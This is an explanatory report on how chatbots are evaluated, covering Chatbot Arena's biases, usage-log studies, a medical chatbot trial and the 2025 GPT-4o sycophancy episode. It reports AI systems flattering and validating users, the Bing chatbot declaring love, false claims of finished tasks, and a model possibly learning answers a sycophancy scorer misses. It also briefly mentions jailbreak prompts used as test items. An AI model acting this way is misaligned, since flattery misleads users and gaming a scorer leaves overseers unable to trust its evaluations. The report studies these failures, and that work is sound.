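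Arena also pointed out that new votes remove the bias from luck. If the best of ten variants starts 15 points too high and then collects three times as many new votes as it had, its score is then only about 4 points too high. The bias still matters because companies advertise their scores at launch, when the lucky early votes count most, as Meta did with its score of 1417.

Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if nobody runs private tests, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have benefited from a favourable error. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and estimated that the leader's score was more than one percentage point too high on seven of them. On 12, the data could not reliably separate several models at the top.

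Singh and colleagues called the private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. Since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had submitted at least four of its variants for Singh and colleagues' experiments. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing models privately, which suggests that some developers did not know they could or lacked the resources to benefit.

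### Unequal shares of the votes and prompts

A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, so it also gets more data when its model appears in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%. On some days one OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

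Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models because it excluded open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own count of 40.9%. The two open categories in Singh and colleagues' paper add up to 38.6%, so the dispute was mainly over the definition of "open". Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It reweights the votes when it calculates ratings so that unequal sampling doesn't bias them, but small developers still miss out on the prompts their models weren't shown.

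Those prompts are useful to developers because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A live test is therefore less resistant to data contamination than it seems, since developers already have some of the prompts that it will use the following month.

Singh and colleagues also criticised how the organisers retired models. They counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had 47. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. More seriously, a retired model keeps a rating from a time when people asked different questions. In a simulation with four models, the researchers gradually changed the main type of task and removed one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed. In response, Arena promised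 to mark retired models clearly.

### Benchmarks made from Arena prompts

Collecting thousands of votes is slow, so the organisers and other researchers also use the Arena's data to build quicker tests. The best known is Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from visitors, chosen for qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge or problem-solving. Instead of voters, a language model compares the tested model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. Developers can run the whole test without showing an unreleased model to the public. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard and the Arena's rankings.

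To find out how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data, researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge.

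| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model better at the Arena's kind of question without making it better overall. MMLU alone can't establish that the model didn't improve overall, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning more facts.

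Arena replied that the experiment used only 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge, not Chatbot Arena. This is a fair objection to any claim that training on Arena data would raise a model's public rating by 112%. The high correlation between the test's scores and Arena ratings doesn't answer the objection, because it came from comparing existing models. Training on Arena conversations might improve a model's scores from GPT-4o more than its ratings from people. Still, the experiment is good evidence that such data can greatly improve a model's score on a test many developers use to predict their Arena rating.

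Other groups have copied the voting format but not the prompts. In *DSArena* (2026), people compare complete data analysis reports. The paper also describes Copilot Arena, which compares code suggestions inside a programmer's editor, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature. Voters in these settings are more likely to know what a good answer looks like, though judging a long report takes far more effort than judging a chat reply.

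### Arena as a company in late 2026

Chatbot Arena is now the main product of a private company, Arena. Three of the 2024 paper's authors run the company, with Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman, according to *Arena*, a page by Lightspeed, one of its investors. The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, January 2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

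Voting is free, and Arena makes its money from a paid evaluation service. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Felicis, another investor, writes that the world's leading model developers use the service, so Arena earns money from companies it ranks. This is a clear conflict of interest, although none of the criticisms described here includes evidence that a customer has bought a better score. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation but not the private tests.

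Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and dated 30 April 2026, address the Llama 4 problem. Arena lists only models that the public can use or soon will be able to. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released version differs. Developers may still choose the system prompt, so a model with the same weights could behave differently on the site than in the developer's own app.

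Arena has only partly addressed criticism of private testing. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every result and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Developers can still test multiple variants and withdraw them, and the results stay private. When a company releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Readers can see from this label that luck may have biased the score, but not how many variants the company tried. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Developers can use the site to try new versions on live users before launch, much like an A/B test.

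Arena has also started to collect votes from longer conversations. It used to ignore votes from chats with a named model, but since March 2026 it has turned 10% of those sessions into anonymous battles, and their votes have counted since 12 May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these battles have longer and harder prompts, but they also bring two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrects for both by adding them to the Bradley–Terry calculation, as it does with style.

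Arena no longer ranks models only by votes. In June it opened Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether people download the files a model makes or have to ask again. Until Arena revised it on 30 September, the score for accepting corrections only measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

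*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists, who all distrusted leaderboard rankings but consulted them anyway, mostly to narrow down the options. They relied more on colleagues when choosing a model. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but narrowing down the options is a sensible use of the ratings. A 100-point lead is good evidence that Arena's voters prefer one model to another, whereas a 10-point lead means winning about 51 votes in every 100 and may be due to chance.

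## What records of real conversations show, and what benchmarks leave out, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena's voters know they are comparing models, so their prompts may not reflect what people ask a chatbot at home or at work. Logs of ordinary conversations would be a better guide, but the companies that hold most of these logs rarely publish them and have mostly released statistics instead. Some researchers have therefore run their own free chatbots and published the conversations.

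### Two public collections

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two, for free and without an account. They accepted terms of use that let the researchers publish what they wrote. About 49% of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model, largely because it was the site's default. Fewer than 1% were with GPT-4.

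Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and coding was the most common subject. Some prompts were so alike that scripts may have submitted them in bulk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and often start with hostile or explicit prompts.

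Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which people would otherwise have had to pay for. From April 2023, they offered the models through two pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors had to accept an agreement on data collection and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. By May 2024, the public collection had 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

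*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's free access without a login may have attracted people on lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. Russia and China together supplied about a quarter of the traffic. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.1% of users' messages in WildChat, about 3.1% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.2% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share. Each figure reflects how the researchers obtained the conversations as much as it reflects chatbot users in general.

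WildChat can also show how a model changes while people are using it. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's messages were more likely to be toxic than the users'. The chatbot's rate then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's update of 27 June. Daily tests by Tu and colleagues found an abrupt change in GPT-3.5's answers on 28 June.

The collection has since grown to 4.8 million conversations without becoming more reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses in the later data. This activity did not look like conversation, so the researchers used only the records from before September 2024 to avoid most of it.

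### What the companies see

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more conversations, but having staff read them would intrude on users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic instead has Claude summarise conversations and shows analysts only the patterns.

Clio first uses a model to write a short description of what each conversation is about. It converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then groups descriptions with similar embeddings, and a model uses examples from each group to write its title and summary. For example, hundreds of requests for help with complaints to landlords might become one group called "Draft letters about housing repairs". Finally, Clio arranges thousands of groups under broader headings.

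To protect privacy, Clio instructs its model to omit private details from both the conversation summaries and the group summaries. It also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from systems like Clio.

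Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics, and it put 94% in the right category. Real conversations may be harder to sort, since WildChat users often changed the subject halfway through.

Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Other groups of people interpreted dreams or asked Claude to run tabletop role-playing games. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation could look harmless by itself, so a tester examining one reply at a time would probably have missed the network.

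In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the largest usage study, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. They excluded business and education plans, people who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. The results therefore leave out teenagers and banned users, two groups that matter for safety.

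An internal tool removed personal details from the messages. GPT-5-mini then classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context, so that "10 more" could be classified as a request for more holiday activities if the conversation was about those. The researchers used separate prompts to classify whether a message was probably part of someone's job, what its topic was, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was expressing a feeling. Nobody on the team read the messages. To check the classifiers, the researchers compared the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat conversations, whose users may write differently from ChatGPT's.

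The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. The share rose mostly because existing users changed their habits, rather than because new users had different ones. The topics changed too:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
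|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming and maths | 12% | 5% |
| Creating or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Over the whole period, programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. At the volume of June 2025, that 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. The 1.9% share may be an underestimate, because the researchers took one message per conversation, regardless of its length. They adjusted for the total number of messages on each day, but describe no adjustment for conversation length. If 1% of conversations were companionship chats of 30 messages and the other 99% averaged three messages, this method would report a companionship share of 1%,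 though those chats would contain about 9% of all messages.

The trend appears to have continued in the most recent figures. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the split between work and other use kept following past trends, and OpenAI has since published data on messages up to September 2026. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), personal use of Claude's website and app rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, leaving about 46% for work in both months. Anthropic attributes the changes partly to winter holidays and an influx of more casual users.

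Claude's users still differ from ChatGPT's. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares the two companies' reports, puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026. By June, Anthropic was classifying 93% of Claude conversations as producing an "artifact", its term for a piece of output.

Some differences between records come from how conversations are categorized rather than from the users. Tamkin and colleagues classified 15% to 25% of conversations in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Claude's own data as coding, whereas Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations that way. *How2Everything* (2026) avoids this problem by applying OpenAI's categories to both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It still found systematic differences between these collections and ChatGPT, so neither is a good substitute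 for ChatGPT's own records.

### Turning requests into tests

Records of real requests can still make good test questions, even if their mix is unusual. Zheng and colleagues took 50 conversations in which visitors had tried to get around a model's safety training and gave the same prompts to several models. A moderation tool flagged 16% of the replies from Llama-2-13B-chat, 34% from GPT-4 and 74% from Alpaca-13B, an open model without safety training. Many ordinary requests are too easy or too vague to separate a strong model from a weaker one. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate how useful other prompts would be for a benchmark. On the 50 rated highest, GPT-4 won 52% of the public's votes against GPT-3.5, compared with 22% on the 50 rated lowest.

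Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea on a larger scale in *WildBench*. They removed WildChat requests that were very short or very long, conversations of more than five turns, non-English and toxic text, and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest in roughly WildChat's original mix of subjects, and human reviewers reduced these to 1,024.

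WildBench also has some protection against data contamination. Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of the public release for use in WildBench, and users had these conversations through OpenAI's API after the company stopped training on API data by default.

For the marking, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus write a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, which people then reviewed. One user had asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with ancient Indian historical references. The checklist for this task asks, among other things, whether the essay is long enough and has the references. GPT-4-Turbo used the checklist to mark each response from 1 to 10. The researchers subtracted 5 from the mark $S$ and doubled the result,

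$$S' = 2(S-5)$$

so a barely acceptable response scores zero and a mark of 8 becomes 6.

A second measure compares each response with those of three other models. A response scores 1 if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 if slightly worse, and -1 if much worse. To counter the judge's preference for long answers, a slight win can become a tie if the winning response is much longer.

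Lin and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena's ratings on difficult English prompts. Among the top six models, the pairwise measure had a correlation of 0.98 with those ratings and the individual marks 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Six models are too few to rank benchmarks by such small differences. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.98 runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1, and the interval for 0.91 covers all but the very top of that range. Across all 14 models with the necessary scores, the individual marks had a correlation of 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 of AlpacaEval 2, an older benchmark with simpler tasks.

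A high correlation with Arena's ratings also doesn't show that WildBench measures what matters to users. The tested model gets a fixed conversation history and writes one more reply, so it never has to respond to the user's reaction. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that on tasks with a correct answer, the checklist score depended mostly on problem-solving, not on how the assistant dealt with the user. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) argues that such checklists reflect a model's interpretation of the request, not the user's opinion of the reply. For example, the person who wanted the G20 essay might have found 1,200 words too long after reading it.

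Newer tests take whole tasks from logs. *K-Bench* (2026) describes RealClawBench, which rebuilds the software environment for 281 tasks from developers' sessions with AI agents and checks the results automatically. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of them. The test can include only tasks whose results a program can check, which excludes much of what people want from a chatbot. K-Bench keeps the original mix of scientific requests but has to rely on judges. Developers can also replay logged conversations through a new model before they release it.

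### Popular uses with no popular test

To find out what the usual benchmarks miss, Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, first identified six uses of chatbots from job tasks rated, in a study of Danish workers, as ones ChatGPT could help a worker finish in half the time. They then checked these uses against Anthropic's data on about four million Claude prompts. Each of the 100 most common tasks, which together covered just over half the prompts, fitted at least one use. Finally, they looked for a benchmark for each use that resembled how people ask for that kind of help.

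| Use | Share of the usage studied | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by models |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None in wide use |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative writing category |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR, which hides similar passages in a long text |
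| Structuring data | 4.0% | None in wide use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. This overlap makes the gap for reviewing work look larger than it is. Miller and Tang count fixing faulty software as both technical assistance and review, and programming benchmarks test that skill. But editing or critiquing a user's own text made up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages, and a model that fixes bugs well may still give poor advice on a cover letter. The benchmarks in the table can also be loose matches for the uses they are paired with. MRCR rewards a model for finding the right passage, but summarizing requires deciding what to leave out.

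The mismatch also appears in benchmarks for agents and specialist subjects. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market, and found that the benchmarks focused on programming, while most employment and economic value were in other kinds of work. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks emphasised science and looking up facts, whereas users wanted broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations.

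A benchmark doesn't have to match the mix of requests in the logs. Questions about chest pain may be rare, but a wrong answer to one can do far more harm than a bad birthday poem. Evaluators can use the logs to find common uses they have overlooked, but they still have to judge which uses are serious enough to test even if they are rare.

### What happens after the chat

A log ends when the user stops typing, so if someone asks how to treat a rash, it doesn't record whether they followed the advice or whether the rash cleared up. Researchers look instead for signs of success in the conversation itself. Chatterji and colleagues had a model check the user's next messages for signs of satisfaction, and by July 2025 good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was highest, above seven, for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, and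 was 2.7 for technical help.

This may reflect how easily people can spot a bad answer. A programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run, but someone seeking reassurance can be pleased with a reply that only flatters them. The period covered includes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users initially seemed to like.

Another problem is that about 59% of WildChat conversations have a single turn, so there is no later message from which to infer the user's reaction. When users do reply, a model can miss their dissatisfaction. In *WildFeedback* (2024), an automatic classifier found only 48% of the cases in which human annotators saw dissatisfaction, though the annotators agreed with 83% of the cases it flagged. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some of these cases were probably ambiguous.

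Anthropic (2026) has the same difficulty because it measures success by asking Claude questions about the transcripts. The company acknowledged in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. In April 2026 it began surveying people about how AI was changing their work. Surveyed people can report what happened after a session, but they may not know whether the advice they took was good.

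Outsiders have less information than the companies do. OpenAI lets them download usage statistics and has published most of its classification prompts, but not the one for satisfaction. Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations can't be released, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* repeats its analysis on WildChat, where others can check it.

Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, does this in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It uses OpenAI's categories to allow a direct comparison, but adds finer topics because "Seeking Information" can cover anything from medical symptoms to celebrity trivia. People who donate their chats may differ from those who don't, and they can hold back conversations they find embarrassing.

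### A controlled test with people

In an experiment, unlike in logs, researchers know the right answer and can ask participants what they concluded. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios at home. Doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

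Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran a version in which a language model played the participant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
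|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average of three | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% in each group | Under 44.2% in each group |
| Control group | About 47% | No clear difference from people using a model |
| Simulated participants using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming a condition, although a benchmark that tested only the models would have suggested the opposite.

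When tested alone, the models received the whole scenario, but participants had to decide which details to type. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the relevant information. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, yet only about a third of its users named one in their final answer. The chatbots often suggested several possible conditions, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

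The second loss would be hard to find in a log. A conversation looks like a success if the chatbot names the right condition and the user thanks it, even when the user then decides the problem is indigestion.

Simulated participants did much better than real ones, and their results varied less. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. This is probably because a language model given a list of symptoms tends to report them fully and clearly and to take up the chatbot's suggestions, while real people forget details or don't realise that they matter. These differences are another reason for caution about tests with simulated users, such as Kirgis and colleagues'.

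The participants were not ill. A person in pain can describe it without consulting a script and has more reason to ask further questions, so the chatbots might have helped real patients more. The three models date from 2024, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the comparison between groups is sound, because participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not.

A developer could run the same experiment on an unreleased model with about 1,300 paid volunteers, whom it could debrief afterwards, instead of waiting for the problem to appear among millions of users. It would first have to know that people were likely to ask a chatbot about their symptoms, which it can learn from usage records.

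## Failures that users noticed first, and the tests that followed, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reports that 71% of users gave the AI answers a thumbs-up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or respond in a tone the company had not intended. According to GeekWire, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and he wrote that the conversation left him too unsettled to sleep.

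Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. The company had not "fully envisioned" that people would use the chatbot for social entertainment, and some sessions lasted two hours. It soon capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. When it announced the cap, Microsoft wrote that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The average rating could therefore stay high while the longest conversations went wrong.

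Microsoft argued that it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab". That is true of unexpected uses, but a tester who kept one conversation going for an hour would have had a good chance of seeing this fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

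OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but a simple weighted average shows how this can happen:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on user ratings. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and two points lower on the user signal. If only the weight changes, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points at $w = 0.2$, and the flattering one leads by 0.2 at $w = 0.4$. Training amplifies these differences. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a frank answer by about 55 at $w = 0.2$ and the odds of a flattering one by about 7 at $w = 0.4$.

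The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

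The accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had misgivings but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and that it created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the reporters' sources are right, the testers had named the problem before the launch. OpenAI's published rules of behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

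OpenAI launched the update because the people who tried it had responded well, and later said the decision was wrong. Willison considered the decision the biggest mistake because the "vibe checks" were meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests missed.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about unearned praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

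OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One of them was that previous version, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a version that Altman found annoying.

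OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised sycophancy tests before deployment, an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and notes on the known limitations of even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

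### Why the A/B test approved it

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts their ratings then shows an improvement. An independent check would have needed different evidence, such as whether the praise was deserved.

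A test can also end before the harm appears. Someone may enjoy a week of encouragement about a business plan and discover only months later, after leaving a job, that the plan was bad. Counting how many users return each day makes this worse, because a person who is becoming dependent on the chatbot looks like a satisfied customer.

OpenAI had some evidence of this danger before the update. In autumn 2024 it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but the finding undermines the assumption that frequent use is a sign of benefit.

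Rare harms are also hard to detect in averages. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. If an update raised that share by a quarter, about 87,500 more of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 would show such signs each week. An A/B test would need about 400,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% threshold, even if it identified every case correctly.

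The two groups together would have been less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI had enough people for such a test, but it lacked a measure of psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Those signs are also hard to detect reliably, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce more false alarms than there were real cases.

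### What OpenAI says it optimises

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a general statement of its aims. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

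An experiment by the chatbot company Chai Research shows that time spent and return visits are different targets. Its app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, and the company openly aimed to increase engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company did this without paying anyone to rank replies. The researchers labelled each past reply according to what the user did next, and trained a small reward model to predict those labels. Without changing the chatbot's weights, they had it write four candidate replies at every turn, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

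The researchers tried three labels. The first marked a reply as good if the conversation continued, the second if the user did not ask the chatbot to write it again, and the third if both conditions held. They gave each resulting system to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
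|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10 users in 100 would have returned on day 30 without the reward model, about 13 would return with the best one. The system that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, and the uncertainty of about 4.5 points on each retention figure is too small to explain the gap between that system and the other two. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that, among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, those with the longest sessions started fewer sessions, though this was only a correlation.

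A company can therefore stop pursuing time spent and still train people to come back. The Chai results also offer OpenAI some support, because not asking for another version of a reply is a rough sign of satisfaction, and selecting for it raised retention considerably. However, Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, so their users may have come back for good advice, entertainment or flattery. The paper is also a rough draft, and some of its percentages still read "X%".

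Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate of daily and weekly return had become an important yardstick inside OpenAI by April 2025. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This doesn't contradict the August statement, but it means OpenAI was trying to raise return visits as well as monitor them. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness while nobody is trying to raise them, but a goal gives staff a reason to favour whatever raises them, and HH had raised them.

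OpenAI has not always given users what they liked. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite protests from people who found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, an estimated 100,000 people, still chose the old model each day. OpenAI risked losing only a small share of its users, so the decision is only modest evidence about its priorities. The company had also begun letting users choose the chatbot's personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

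In January 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and added that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The statement doesn't mention return visits, although advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want them, since each visit is another chance to show an ad. That June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented more frequent use as a sign that people were deepening their use of the product. According to a South Korean news report, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), OpenAI had wanted a billion users by the end of 2025 and announced that it had reached that number seven months late. Outsiders can't tell from these sources how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when it chooses between two versions of a model.

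### Tests written after the harm

OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, its next main model, on 7 August 2025, 15 weeks after the faulty update. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a model fixed messages that resemble those from real users and could elicit flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

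OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the test scored answers in the same way, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to give sycophantic answers that the scorer misses. The fall in sycophancy in live traffic is better evidence because nobody chose those messages for a test. Human graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also found less sycophancy in GPT-5, though agreement among them on that label was low.

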